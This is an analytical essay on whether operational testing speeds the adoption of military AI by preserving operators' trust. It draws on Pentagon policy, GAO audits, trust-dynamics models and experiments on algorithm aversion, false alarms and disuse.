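# Does Testing Speed the Adoption of Military AI by Preserving Operators' Trust?

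## The claim that testing speeds adoption

Armed forces test new equipment before ordinary units receive it, and they now have to decide how much testing to require for artificial intelligence (AI). The systems range from software that picks out vehicles in aerial imagery to large language models, the text-writing AI behind chatbots. Officials at the US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, counted 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress.

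One side in the debate counts testing as delay. Each month a system spends on a test range is a month troops go without it, and a rival may be using the time better. The other side replies that testing prevents longer delays later. If a system reaches troops too early, it will fail in front of them, they will stop using it or their commanders will restrict it, and regaining their trust will take longer than the test would have taken. This argument is attractive because it spares officials a choice between speed and caution, but it depends on a factual claim about how people respond when a machine fails, and that claim could be wrong.

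### Trust, reliance and two kinds of test

Operator trust is a user's willingness to rely on a system when an error would have consequences. Trustworthiness is how well the system performs in the conditions of use, whatever users believe. Either can change without the other. For example, users may distrust a good system because of a rumour, or trust a bad one because it writes fluently.

A decision aid is software that recommends, ranks or classifies while a person decides. Suppose one labels vehicles correctly 95% of the time in clear daylight and 60% of the time in fog. An analyst who accepts most of the daylight labels and rechecks the fog ones has calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches the system's reliability in each situation. A colleague who accepts the fog labels unchecked over-trusts the aid, and researchers call that reliance misuse. Someone who saw it fail in fog and now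 switches it off on clear days as well under-trusts it, and researchers call that rejection disuse. The claim that testing speeds adoption is mostly about disuse. But accurate test results would also give analysts reason to use this aid less in fog, so better testing would not necessarily increase use everywhere.

Fielding a system means delivering it to military units for real use, while adoption means regular use by the people it was meant for. GenAI.mil, a Pentagon project to give three million civilian and military staff access to commercial AI models, can field a new model as soon as the accounts work, but adoption depends on how many of those people keep using it.

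Developers and programme offices (the government teams that manage a purchase) run developmental tests while building a system, to find and fix faults. They might, for instance, run an image classifier on pictures that were not in its training data. Operational testing usually comes later, before full fielding. Ordinary military users operate the system under realistic conditions, such as poor weather or broken communications, and evaluators judge whether a unit can do its job with it. These users may also see the system fail, but there are few of them and less is at stake than after fielding.

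Christopher Collins, then the Pentagon official in charge of developmental testing, wrote the foreword to the Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook for testers, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems*. In it, he wrote that testing for calibrated trust and for how people and machines work together would be critical to avoid costly rework. Avoiding rework saves time regardless of how anyone feels about the system. Engineers can save months by catching a fault before delivery, even if no operator would ever have noticed it. According to the argument about trust, a fault that appears after delivery also damages operators' trust, which engineers cannot restore just by fixing the fault.

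### From "Building Trust Through Testing" to 2026

In October 2020, Michèle Flournoy, Avril Haines and Gabrielle Chefitz argued in "Building Trust Through Testing" that a robust system of testing would increase trust in AI and therefore speed its deployment, according to a summary by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Flournoy had been under secretary of defense for policy, and Haines had been deputy national security adviser. WestExec Advisors, a consulting firm that Flournoy helped to found, published the report. The three supported military AI, and in the opening paragraphs they wrote that they expected machine learning to improve the speed and quality of battlefield decisions.

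Flournoy, Haines and Chefitz argued that testing would speed adoption if it was reformed, a condition that later versions of the thesis tend to drop. Flournoy said at the launch, as CSET's *Flournoy, Haines and Chefitz Defense Department Must Modernize to Support Artificial Intelligence* records, that the Pentagon's established testing system was poorly suited to AI. More testing of that kind might well have slowed adoption. One difficulty is that a machine-learning system can perform well on data like those it learned from and fail badly when conditions change. Another is that an adversary will try to poison the data or provoke a malfunction, so Flournoy wanted the Pentagon to invest in red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. The report also called for a framework that fits the testing to the risk, and for a body to coordinate testing across the department.

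They took the worry about delay seriously. Jane Pinelis, who ran testing at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said at the same event that people inside the department feared testing could become a "bottleneck", according to CSET's reprint of a news story from the launch, *Former national security leaders want DOD to work more collaboratively on AI*. Flournoy agreed that striking the wrong balance between testing and speed could cost the United States its technical advantage. Four years later, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, was still recommending better digital tools, newer infrastructure, a trained workforce and clearer oversight for testing in its *DSB Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024).

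By 2022 the argument was official policy. According to GAO, the Pentagon argued in that year's plan for "Responsible AI", its name for the effort to make AI systems safe and trustworthy, that trust would overcome hesitancy and so speed adoption. Officials told GAO that the division running the effort was tasked with accelerating adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, while also streamlining rules.

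Jordan Kane and Hamza Chaudhry make the claim more sharply in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026). Kane is a fellow at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, and Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI. They accept that many of the Pentagon's procedures deserved to be scrapped, but argue that the department has not built the capacity to evaluate what it now deploys so quickly.

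They give two reasons why testing would speed adoption. The first is that if developers and officials hurry a model into use before anyone has mapped how it fails, operators learn not to trust it, and "systems operators don't trust get bypassed in the field." The second is that a commander "only fields what has passed a test they trust", so properly funded testing would get systems adopted sooner. These mechanisms need different evidence. A commander refuses a system before it has been delivered or has failed, and a good test report might answer the objection, whereas an operator refuses it after delivery and may never have read the report.

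Kane and Chaudhry describe no actual case of operators bypassing a system. In the two failures they recount in most detail, they say people relied on the machine too much. In the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, American air defence batteries destroyed one allied and one American aircraft. The second failure involved Lavender, an Israeli targeting system. Human reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each target it suggested, according to an investigation by +972 Magazine, parts of which the Israeli military disputes. Over-trust is a good reason to test, but it gives no reason to expect that troops will leave an untested system unused, and it suggests that an army can adopt a bad system quickly.

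Kane and Chaudhry are more persuasive about where the delay comes from. Before software can run on a government network, it needs an authority to operate, a certificate that it will not endanger the network's security. This can take twelve to eighteen months, and in a mid-2026 survey of department decision-makers, none reported getting one in under six months. Kane and Chaudhry would let fast-changing models start on provisional certificates. They would still require a separate evaluation, which nobody could relax, of whether the system does what its vendor promises, in which conditions, and how it fails. If they have the timings right, an official who complains that checks held up a system for a year may be describing the wait for network authorization, and cutting operational tests would recover little of that year.

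### The case for speed

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, set out the opposing position in his department's January 2026 AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the match between an AI's behaviour and what people intend. He listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with network authorisations, contracting rules and hiring rules. Hegseth also said publicly that the department now regards such barriers as operational risks, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

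Under the strategy, a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and reports to the under secretary for research and engineering can waive any requirement not set by statute. The Chief Digital and AI Office, which leads the Pentagon's work on AI, must arrange with vendors to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release. Hegseth made deployment within that period a primary criterion for buying models.

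In the strategy, Hegseth ordered the office to measure how much soldiers use each tool and how it affects missions, and to base decisions about continued funding largely on those figures. Operators are to try new tools, report back within days and receive updates faster than an enemy can adapt. Much of the testing therefore moves from test ranges to military units. Hegseth wanted the strategy's seven lead projects to set a standard of rapid iteration "where failure accelerates learning and improvement."

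Evidence could settle this disagreement. Hegseth treats a failure in an operator's hands as information that is better to have sooner. Kane and Chaudhry expect the same failure to teach the operator to avoid the system. Both may be right about different tools. A staff officer who finds an invented reference in a draft loses ten minutes and perhaps learns to check references. A crew that fires on a friendly aircraft because of a false label can learn from the error only after serious harm. The strategy's language about speed covers both office software and battle management, so it is hard to defend as a single rule.

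A better argument for haste is that developers replace their models every few months, so by the end of a year-long test, the model tested would already have been replaced. Kane and Chaudhry concede that testing a model once and then deploying it for good is obsolete. They want independent centres to repeat the tests on each new version, comparing its accuracy with that of human analysts and observing how closely operators check its output when working at wartime speed. The present staff probably could not do all of this within 30 days.

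President Trump continued this approach in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June. According to Kane and Chaudhry, it calls for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and requires agencies to deploy new models within about a month. It also makes assurance, meaning evidence that AI is reliable, controllable and lawful, one of its four pillars, and orders work on standard testing methods. But it doesn't assign assurance to a particular office or provide money for it. The administration therefore officially supports testing too, and the dispute is over whether testing must come before use and who will pay for it.

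### Fewer people to run the tests

The cuts to testing had begun a year earlier. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered a reorganisation of the office that oversees operational tests of major weapons (Department of Defense, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, 2025). He cited an internal review that had found redundant functions, not required by statute, that hindered the quick deployment of the best systems. The order cut the office's staff by about half, from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader), according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). USNI News put the budget cut at 80 percent, as cited in a letter on the reorganisation from the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

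GAO reviewed the office's new structure in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published at the end of June. It concluded that the changes had reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing across 173 weapon programmes. The posts cut included those of many action officers, who assess individual programmes. Kane and Chaudhry add that the office has dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list and has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models.

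The Responsible AI Division, which is responsible for building trust, was also short of staff. The October audit found that it had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026, a figure Oliverio (2026) also reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the audit, reports that officials told the auditors the division was unlikely to fill the vacancies while the department restructured it. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of work in the 2022 plan were still incomplete. The council that coordinates the effort across the services did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still had no charter setting how often it should meet. GAO notes that the department also moved the whole AI office in August 2025 from the deputy secretary to the under secretary for research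 and engineering. The under secretary, who is responsible for the Barrier Removal Board, now also supervises the people who are supposed to build trust through testing.

GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI system each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that three respondents did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and four said their offices had identified no operational risks. GAO cautioned that the ten cases do not represent all 378. The Pentagon agreed with both of the audit's recommendations, which were to give the council a charter and to act on staffing.

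These findings show that the Pentagon has little capacity to test AI and less independent oversight of testing in general than it had in early 2025, but not that adoption has slowed. The auditors counted posts, meetings and finished tasks, which are weak evidence of how operators use AI. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed its own July 2026 deadline for first demonstrations of the lead projects, but they do not attribute the delay to distrust.

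### Three claims in one

The claim that testing speeds adoption combines three claims: that failures reduce trust, that reduced trust delays adoption, and that testing would have prevented the failures. People often offer evidence for one of these as if it also proved the other two.

How a failure affects adoption depends largely on how much trust operators lose and how widely that loss spreads. An operator may lose confidence in the system only under the conditions where it failed, which is calibration and does not harm adoption elsewhere. Or the operator may lose trust in the whole system, and perhaps in similar ones. Researchers can study this in a laboratory by making an automated aid err on purpose and recording what the user does next.

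Reduced trust does not necessarily delay adoption. Soldiers use much of their equipment because they are ordered to, and their superiors have a reason to insist because money is tied to Hegseth's usage figures. Trust may also return within days of a fix. The argument holds only if skipping a test loses more time to refusal, restriction and repair than the test would have taken. Even a steep drop in trust in a laboratory cannot show this, so the evidence has to come largely from systems in service, where one can see whether units stopped using them and for how long.

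The claim that testing would have prevented the failures needs separate support. A test prevents a failure only if it reproduces the conditions in which the system later fails and someone with authority acts on the result. Kane and Chaudhry themselves describe the Patriot that shot down the two aircraft as a mature system with decades of testing behind it.

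## When a field failure costs more time than a test

A simple inequality shows when testing would save time. Let T be the number of months that testing adds before fielding. Let p0 be the chance that an untested system fails badly enough to destroy its operators' trust, and p1 the chance that a tested one does. Let D be the months of adoption lost after such a failure, while operators refuse the system, commanders restrict it or engineers try to win users back. On average, testing saves time when

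(p0 − p1) × D > T

Suppose, for illustration, that a six-month test cuts the chance of such a failure from 40% to 10%. Whether the test saves time overall then depends on D.

| Months of adoption lost after a failure (D) | Average months saved (0.3 × D) | Net effect of a six-month test |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.6 | 2.4 months slower |
| 20 | 6.0 | no difference |
| 24 | 7.2 | 1.2 months faster |

The test breaks even when D is 20 months, which is T divided by the fall in the chance of failure. That fall can't exceed 100%, so for the test to save time, D must be longer than the delay from testing, and usually several times longer. If operators would forgive a failure within a week, a six-month delay wouldn't save time, though the test might still be worth running to save lives.

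These figures are averages. Even when D is 24 months, six in ten untested systems never have the failure, and their users get them half a year sooner. The other four in ten lose two years each. An official who had seen only a few programmes skip their tests could honestly report that skipping them usually worked.

T is the delay a test adds, which may be shorter than the test itself. A six-month test that ran during a year-long wait for network authorisation would add no delay, so even a small reduction in risk would make it worthwhile. But under the Pentagon's 30-day target for new models, the same test would add about five months.

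D may also never end. Kalish and Lilien (1986), in *A Market Entry Timing Model for New Technologies*, modelled how a technology spreads when early buyers' bad experiences put other people off. They applied the model to a US Department of Energy proposal for 100 demonstration homes with solar panels in the Southwest. They found a case for waiting several years, because starting too early risked reducing the share of the market that solar power would eventually reach. If a failure has the same effect on a military system, some units never adopt it, and a count of lost months understates the damage.

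### How quickly trust falls and returns

A simple model helps estimate D. In it, an operator's trust ranges from 0 to 1. Each success closes 5% of the gap between current trust and full trust, and each failure removes 30% of current trust.

When an operator whose trust is 0.80 sees the system fail, trust drops to 0.56, leaving a gap of 0.44 to full trust. Each success shrinks the gap by a twentieth, so after n successes it is 0.44 × 0.95ⁿ. Trust takes 16 successes to return to 0.80, where the gap is 0.20. Under the same rule, trust averages 0.80 in the long run only if the system succeeds about 96% of the time. At 90% it averages 0.60, so engineers who fixed a few common faults before fielding could raise trust considerably.

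The time it takes to see 16 successes depends on how often the job calls for the system. An analyst who uses a decision aid eight times a day will see them in two days. A crew that uses its system in earnest once a month will need sixteen months, assuming it can recognize a success. D could therefore be trivial for office software and very long for a weapon, even if both groups of users react to failure in the same way.

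A 30% loss is severe. In a low-stakes memory task in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), a failure lowered trust only about three times as much as a success raised it. The 30% loss is meant to represent the effect of something like an attack on a friendly aircraft, which nobody can stage as an experiment.

Under the rule, a newcomer and a veteran also react to a failure in the same way. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) offers a more realistic model, in which each user has running totals of good experience, α, and bad experience, β. Trust is α/(α + β). A success adds a fixed amount to α, and a failure adds a fixed amount to β. The model is Bayesian, meaning that it treats trust as an estimate that people revise with each new piece of evidence. Each piece changes the estimate less as the totals grow.

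Suppose a success adds 20 to an operator's success total and a failure adds 50 to the failure total, values that Guo and Yang use in an illustration. A newcomer with totals of 80 and 20 has trust of 0.80, and one failure cuts it to 0.53. A veteran with totals of 800 and 200 also starts at 0.80, but the same failure cuts trust only to 0.76. Both need ten successes to get back to 0.80, but the newcomer's trust falls much further, and the newcomer is more likely to give up before those successes arrive. A test that removes failures from the first weeks of use would therefore be worth more than one that removes the same number later.

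Guo and Yang checked their model against trust reports from 39 people, each of whom did 100 trials with four simulated drones that looked for threats. For most participants, failures did affect trust more than successes. The model's typical error was 0.07 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 for two older models. Like the 5% and 30% rule, those older models don't reduce the effect of each event as experience grows. Four participants reported very low trust almost throughout, so there was little trust for a test to protect. The experiment took about an hour and the drones' reliability never changed, so it provides no direct evidence about how people respond when engineers fix a system months after a serious failure.

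### The disuse trap

The 16 successes help only if the operator sees them. Suppose the operator in the example consults the system only when trust is above 0.60. The failure lowers trust to 0.56, so the operator stops using the system. Trust then stays at 0.56 however good the system becomes. Even if engineers fix the fault the next day, the operator doesn't see the improvement.

The outcome is much milder if people cut back instead of quitting. An operator who used the system on 56% of tasks after the failure, and on more as trust returned, would need about 23 tasks to recover instead of 16. Recovery time therefore depends heavily on how abruptly reliance falls when trust does. Lee and See argue in *Trust in automation* that trust guides reliance most when a system is too complex for people to understand fully, which is true of most AI. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators'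 Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) models the feedback mathematically, with an operator's early choices between automatic and manual control affecting later events and therefore later choices.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call the general pattern the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards won't sit on a cold one either. People who repeat what worked will find out when they have overrated something, because they keep trying it, but they are much less likely to find out when they have underrated something, because they have stopped trying it. This biases them against new and risky options, even if they don't particularly dislike novelty or risk.

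The bias appears even when people cut back on trying something rather than stop. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, describes people who try something twice, then ten more times if their average result is above zero and just once more otherwise. The true average is zero. People whose first two results average +1 end up at +0.17 on average, because the ten further results outweigh the first two, while those who start at −1 end up at −0.67. About 59% of people in this example finish with too low an opinion, although everyone only averages their own results. The bias fades as people gather more results, and it is larger when results vary more. An erratic system would therefore be underrated more than a steady one of the same average quality.

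Denrell proves that if people made proper allowance for small samples, the bias would vanish on average, but most of them would still end up with a belief below the average quality of the things they might have been trying. A minority with high opinions would balance them out, which does little to help a force trying to get most of its units to use a system.

Armed forces have ways out of the trap that consumers lack. A commander can order a unit to keep using a system after a failure. In Denrell's example, the bias in the average disappears if the number of further trials doesn't depend on how the early ones went. Engineers could also run the repaired system in the background and show operators how its answers compare with their own. But Denrell and March point out that whatever protects good options from hasty rejection, as such orders might, also makes people persist longer with bad ones.

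Colleagues can also help restore trust. In the mathematical model in *TIP* (2023), people revise their trust in a robot when they learn how much a colleague trusts it, and they give more weight to colleagues they trust. A unit that kept using a repaired system could therefore persuade others to return to it. Distrust can spread the same way, so a single failure might lead people who never saw it to stop using the system.

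### Tests that change nothing

The inequality assumes that testing lowers the chance of failure. If testers find a fault and nobody acts on it, p1 equals p0, the expected saving is zero, and the test only adds delay. The best reply is that someone should have the authority to hold a system back until engineers fix the fault. That is sensible, but the argument for testing then depends on how an organisation behaves, and the Patriot's history is relevant to how often findings are ignored. The Pentagon's operational test office has also lost about half its staff, so the gap between p0 and p1 may narrow even for systems that are still tested.

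Tests can also miss rare failures. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses has about a one in ten chance of failing in a test of 100 uses, but it will almost certainly fail in its first 10,000 uses in the field. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 uses without a failure. If the rare failure is the one that destroys trust, p1 may be barely lower than p0.

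Testers can partly answer this by concentrating their trials on fog, jamming and deliberate deception, where failures are more common, so that they find more faults per trial than ordinary use would. Such trials may also reduce D without reducing p1. An analyst who knows from the test report that an aid is poor in fog may tolerate a wrong label on a foggy day and keep using the aid in clear weather. None of this helps much with a failure that nobody thought to look for.

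### Results that reach the users, and results that don't

Testing might speed adoption even if it prevented no failures. *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) models a company that needs a regulator's approval before it can sell a product. The regulator has a higher standard than the company and can refuse approval, so the company runs more experiments than it otherwise would. The approved products may be hardly any better, but people know more about them, so buyers are more willing to try a product and quicker to switch to a better one.

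This resembles the commander who fields only what has passed a test. If C is the number of months that such confidence saves, the condition becomes (p0 − p1) × D + C > T. In the losing case above, where D is 12 months, the six-month test would break even if C were 2.4 months.

Medicine provides some evidence that C can be real. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (2020), Grennan and Town studied coronary stents, the small tubes that hold heart arteries open, from 2004 to 2013. American regulators required proof that a stent was both safe and effective, while European regulators required only proof of safety. European doctors could therefore often use a stent while its American trial was still running. As the trials went on, European doctors used those stents more often and more consistently. Neither change occurred with stents that were not in American trials.

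Gathering the extra evidence took time, and stents sold in both markets reached European doctors an average of ten months before American doctors. Grennan and Town still estimate that total benefit to patients and producers would be greatest if trials ran at least 16 to 17 months longer than European rules required, which is close to American practice. Their estimate is for total benefit, not the fastest adoption, so it can't be used as a value for T.

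Heart specialists follow trials closely and choose which stent to use. Many soldiers neither follow tests of their equipment nor choose it. An operator who never hears of a test gains no confidence from it, so for that operator C is zero. The rest of the argument still holds, because operators benefit when engineers remove a fault, whether or not they read the test report. But an army that hopes to build trust by testing has to tell its operators what the tests found, including the bad results.

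### The case for fielding early

Hegseth's view that early failures speed up learning has serious theoretical support. A test range might need months to produce 3,000 uses of a system, whereas an office tool with thousands of users could reach that number in a morning. Early use can also build trust by itself. If users begin with easy tasks, they accumulate successes before the first serious failure, and in Guo and Yang's model that failure then reduces their trust less.

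Software is also cheap to fix after release. In *Sell First, Fix Later* (2006), Arora, Caulkins and Telang analyse a company that can repair every copy of a program for about the cost of writing one patch, which gives it a reason to release early and repair later. Even so, they find that a monopolist releases its software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. AI developers can similarly update a model for all its users at once.

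Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, ask how much learning should come before a product's release and how much after. In their model, an ideal planner tests a product until the evidence is good enough to release it or bad enough to abandon it. After release, the planner keeps learning from use and withdraws the product if enough bad news arrives. They conclude that when a product would bring the public large benefits that its maker doesn't collect, approval should come earlier and more of the learning should happen afterward. Their example is a COVID-19 vaccine. A similar argument could apply to a system that troops need urgently.

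However, the planner in this model interprets bad news correctly and users' feelings play no part, so an early failure never reduces trust more than it should. Learning from use also requires someone to collect the results. Grennan and Town found that European hospitals learned practically nothing about stents from using them, which they attribute to the lack of any systematic record linking stents to patients' outcomes. The Pentagon could easily repeat that mistake, because some of its offices were unsure who would monitor their AI after deployment.

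Early fielding therefore makes most sense where errors do little damage and are easy to spot, users report them, and someone can withdraw the system quickly. Where errors could do serious damage, an army can still field a system early to a few volunteer units, so that fewer people see the first failures. But if evaluators also watch those units and can stop the wider release, this is very close to operational testing.

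### The military cost of waiting

The inequality gives every month equal weight, but a month without a useful system may matter far more in wartime than later. If each month of testing delay did twice as much harm as each month lost after a failure, the break-even value of D in the example would double from 20 months to 40. This is probably the strongest reason to reject the argument about trust in an emergency, even if all its assumptions about operators are true.

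The best answer is that waiting deprives troops only of what the system would actually have contributed. A system with a 40% chance of failing its users badly may contribute less than its supporters expect, and troops usually have an older method to fall back on. The inequality also leaves out the direct harm from a failure. If a failure could kill friendly troops, a commander may reasonably accept a test that delays adoption by a few months on average.

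Rivalry complicates this, because delay looks worse to each side when the other is rushing. In *I Don't "Recall"*, Kim, Koenigsberg and Ofek (2022) model companies that can either run a slow test that removes every defect or launch at once and risk a recall. Competition can lead both companies to skip the test, even though both would earn more if they both committed to testing. Part of the pressure to rush in the model comes from the chance that a rival will go bankrupt, which has no close military equivalent. Still, two armed forces could each field untested systems because the other does, when both would be better off testing first.

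## Experiments on how errors reduce trust

Laboratory experiments leave little doubt that people trust an automated aid less when it makes errors, but the results are much less consistent on whether people then stop using it.

### A simulated dairy and a hidden soldier

Some of the earliest work used a simulated pasteurisation plant. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments in which operators chose between automatic and manual control while faults occurred. A fault affected trust over several trials. Trust only partly explained how much operators used the automation. Lee's model combined their trust, their confidence in running the plant by hand and their general bias for or against automation, and accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in their use of the three automatic controllers.

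Operators drop a faulty system more readily if they are confident they can do the job themselves. An analyst can go back to examining images by eye, but a crew facing a salvo of missiles may have no manual method that is fast enough, and may keep using a system it distrusts.

Distrust can make a system less useful even when people keep using it. In another process-control simulation, Muir and Moray found that operators used automation they trusted and did the work by hand when they distrusted it. The less they trusted the automation, the more closely they monitored it. A unit that rechecks every output still logs in every day, so the usage figures that Hegseth ordered could be high even if the system saved no time.

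Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, used a task closer to combat. In three studies, students at Cameron University judged whether slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post in Oklahoma, each contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid gave its own answer. The students initially assumed that the aid was trustworthy. After seeing it err, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless they had an explanation of why it might make mistakes. Their high expectations may be part of the reason, since a single error contradicts a belief that machines don't err.

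### Abandoning an algorithm that does better

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known evidence that people overreact to a machine's errors. In the first study, participants played admissions officers and forecast how well real business students had done, as a percentile of the class. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the correct answers, some made 15 forecasts of their own and saw how they had done, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students.

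The model's forecasts were off by about 23 percentiles on average, and the participants' by nearly 27. Even so, people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same when participants ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, a task in which the model's errors were about half as large as people's. More than 1,000 people took part in the largest of those studies.

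Across all five studies, 83% of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. In the four studies with a comparison group, even these people chose the model less often than participants who had never seen its forecasts, although in one study the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The fall in confidence behind these choices was modest. In the first study, participants who hadn't seen any forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 on a scale from 1 to 5, and those who had seen only the model's 15 forecasts rated it at 2.49, a difference of about 14% of the scale's range. But this drop left people about equally confident in the model and in themselves, and most people who were equally confident in both chose themselves. An operator may therefore give up a system without thinking it worse than the alternative. Participants were more forgiving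 of their own mistakes. Seeing a human's errors significantly reduced confidence in that human only in the study where the human was a stranger.

These results are weaker support for the testing argument than they seem. Engineers could not have removed the model's errors, because a student's success is hard to predict from an application and even the best available model will often be wrong. If users abandon a system because of errors like these, the chance that a tested system loses their trust (p1) may be nearly as high as the chance that an untested one does (p0).

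An honest test report might even make users less willing to use a system. The participants most willing to use the model had heard that "thoughtful analysts" built it but hadn't seen any of its results. In the inequality, C (the time that confidence in a test saves) could therefore be negative. However, reading a summary of test results may affect users differently from watching an aid make mistakes one at a time, and a report can show the human error rate alongside the aid's.

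In six other experiments, reported in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The preference weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did. These results are compatible with algorithm aversion, because people can start with a good opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see mistakes, as Dzindolet's students did. New users' enthusiasm for a military system is therefore weak evidence of what they will do after its first bad error, particularly if they are experts.

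### Whether early errors do more harm

Guo and Yang's model implies that a failure harms trust most in the first days of use. To test this, researchers would have to show two groups the same errors in different orders. Sanchez observed in a Georgia Tech dissertation, *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, that earlier researchers had almost completely ignored how errors are distributed over time.

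One experiment suggests that early errors can have a lasting effect on trust. An aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% over 300 trials, but users' trust kept falling throughout, even after the aid had become perfect, according to a researcher's post on a Dalhousie University blog, *Most people don't trust automation and it gets worse the more they work with it*. Guo and Yang's model can't produce this result, because in it every success raises trust. If soldiers reacted the same way, steadily improving a poor system after fielding it would not restore their trust. But boredom or fatigue from 300 similar trials may also have lowered trust, and only a comparison with people who saw the same errors late could show how much of the decline the early errors caused.

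Whether early or late errors seem to reduce trust more also depends on when researchers measure trust. At the end of a session, an error from the last few minutes will be freshest in people's minds. An army cares more about how much operators use a system in total over months, and an early failure can reduce use for longer than a late one.

An aid's first failure can also do harm because the operator trusts the aid too much. An operator who has never seen the aid fail may have stopped checking it, and so may miss the error. Wickens and Xu (2002), in *Automation Trust, Reliability and Attention*, a review of earlier experiments, separate the effects of the first failure from those of later ones for this kind of reason. Someone who has seen one failure is more likely to be watching for the next.

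An experiment shows why some loss of trust can be useful. In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (Yeh and Wickens, 2001), 16 military personnel flew a simulated drone and searched for camouflaged targets, some of which were pointed out by cues on the display. The cues were right either every time or 75% of the time. They helped people find the targets they expected, but drew attention away from unexpected ones. The less reliable cues helped less, but people using them were also less likely to overlook targets the cues had left out.

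### False alarms and misses

An aid that watches for threats can give a false alarm about something harmless or miss a real threat. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors in a simulated drone collision avoidance task*, compared these two errors with 68 participants who monitored drones. The aid was either perfect or 70% reliable, and the unreliable versions differed in their mix of false alarms and misses, according to Yamani's (2025) presentation of the same NASA-funded research, *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust in Highly Automated AAM Environments*.

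False alarms and misses reduced trust by similar amounts when they were equally noticeable. Trust grew during the experiment only among people whose aid made no errors. But the two kinds of error changed behaviour differently. People with an aid prone to false alarms obeyed its alarms less often, and people with an aid prone to misses were less willing to assume that no alarm meant no danger.

Two aids with the same overall accuracy can therefore fall into disuse for different reasons. After too many false alarms, a crew starts to ignore the warnings, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Nuisance activations in aircraft raise the same worry. When an aid misses too many threats, the crew keeps watching for them itself, so the aid saves little work. A commander can't tell which problem to expect if the test report gives only the percentage of correct answers.

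Designers often choose to accept many false alarms. They usually set the alarm to go off on weak evidence because they assume that a miss would do more harm, as *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) points out. When real threats are rare, a larger share of the alarms are false. Suppose an aid detects 95% of hostile aircraft and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The table shows what a crew would see over 10,000 aircraft on a test range, where half are hostile, and in service, where one in 100 is.

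| | Test range | Service |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile aircraft | 5,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 4,750 | 95 |
| False alarms | 250 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 5% | 84% |

The aid is equally accurate in both places. But a crew that trained with it on the range would find that about five alarms in six were now false, and might well conclude that it had broken. Operational testers can discover this problem by running long tests in which almost nothing hostile appears. Officials in a hurry may see these tests as the easiest to cut because they take so long.

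Aids that help soldiers tell friend from foe recognise a friend by the reply from a transponder, a device that answers a radio signal automatically. They label a target without a working transponder "unknown", whether it is hostile, neutral or friendly. A soldier who reads "unknown" as "enemy" may fire on an ally, even though the aid hasn't made an error in the usual sense.

### One bad drone among good ones

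Operators who see one system fail may also lose trust in others. Psychologists call this the pull-down effect, and the evidence for it is mixed. If this effect occurs, a failure does much more harm than delaying the faulty system by months, because one programme office's hasty testing can also slow the adoption of systems that other offices tested carefully.

*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment by Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and colleagues on whether one unreliable drone reduces pilots' trust in others. Thirteen experienced fighter pilots, some of them retired, each flew six scenarios in a realistic cockpit simulator, watching four drones for errors and choosing one to strike a ground target. In four of the scenarios, one drone was unreliable. It added to the pilots' workload but didn't significantly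 reduce their trust in the other drones.

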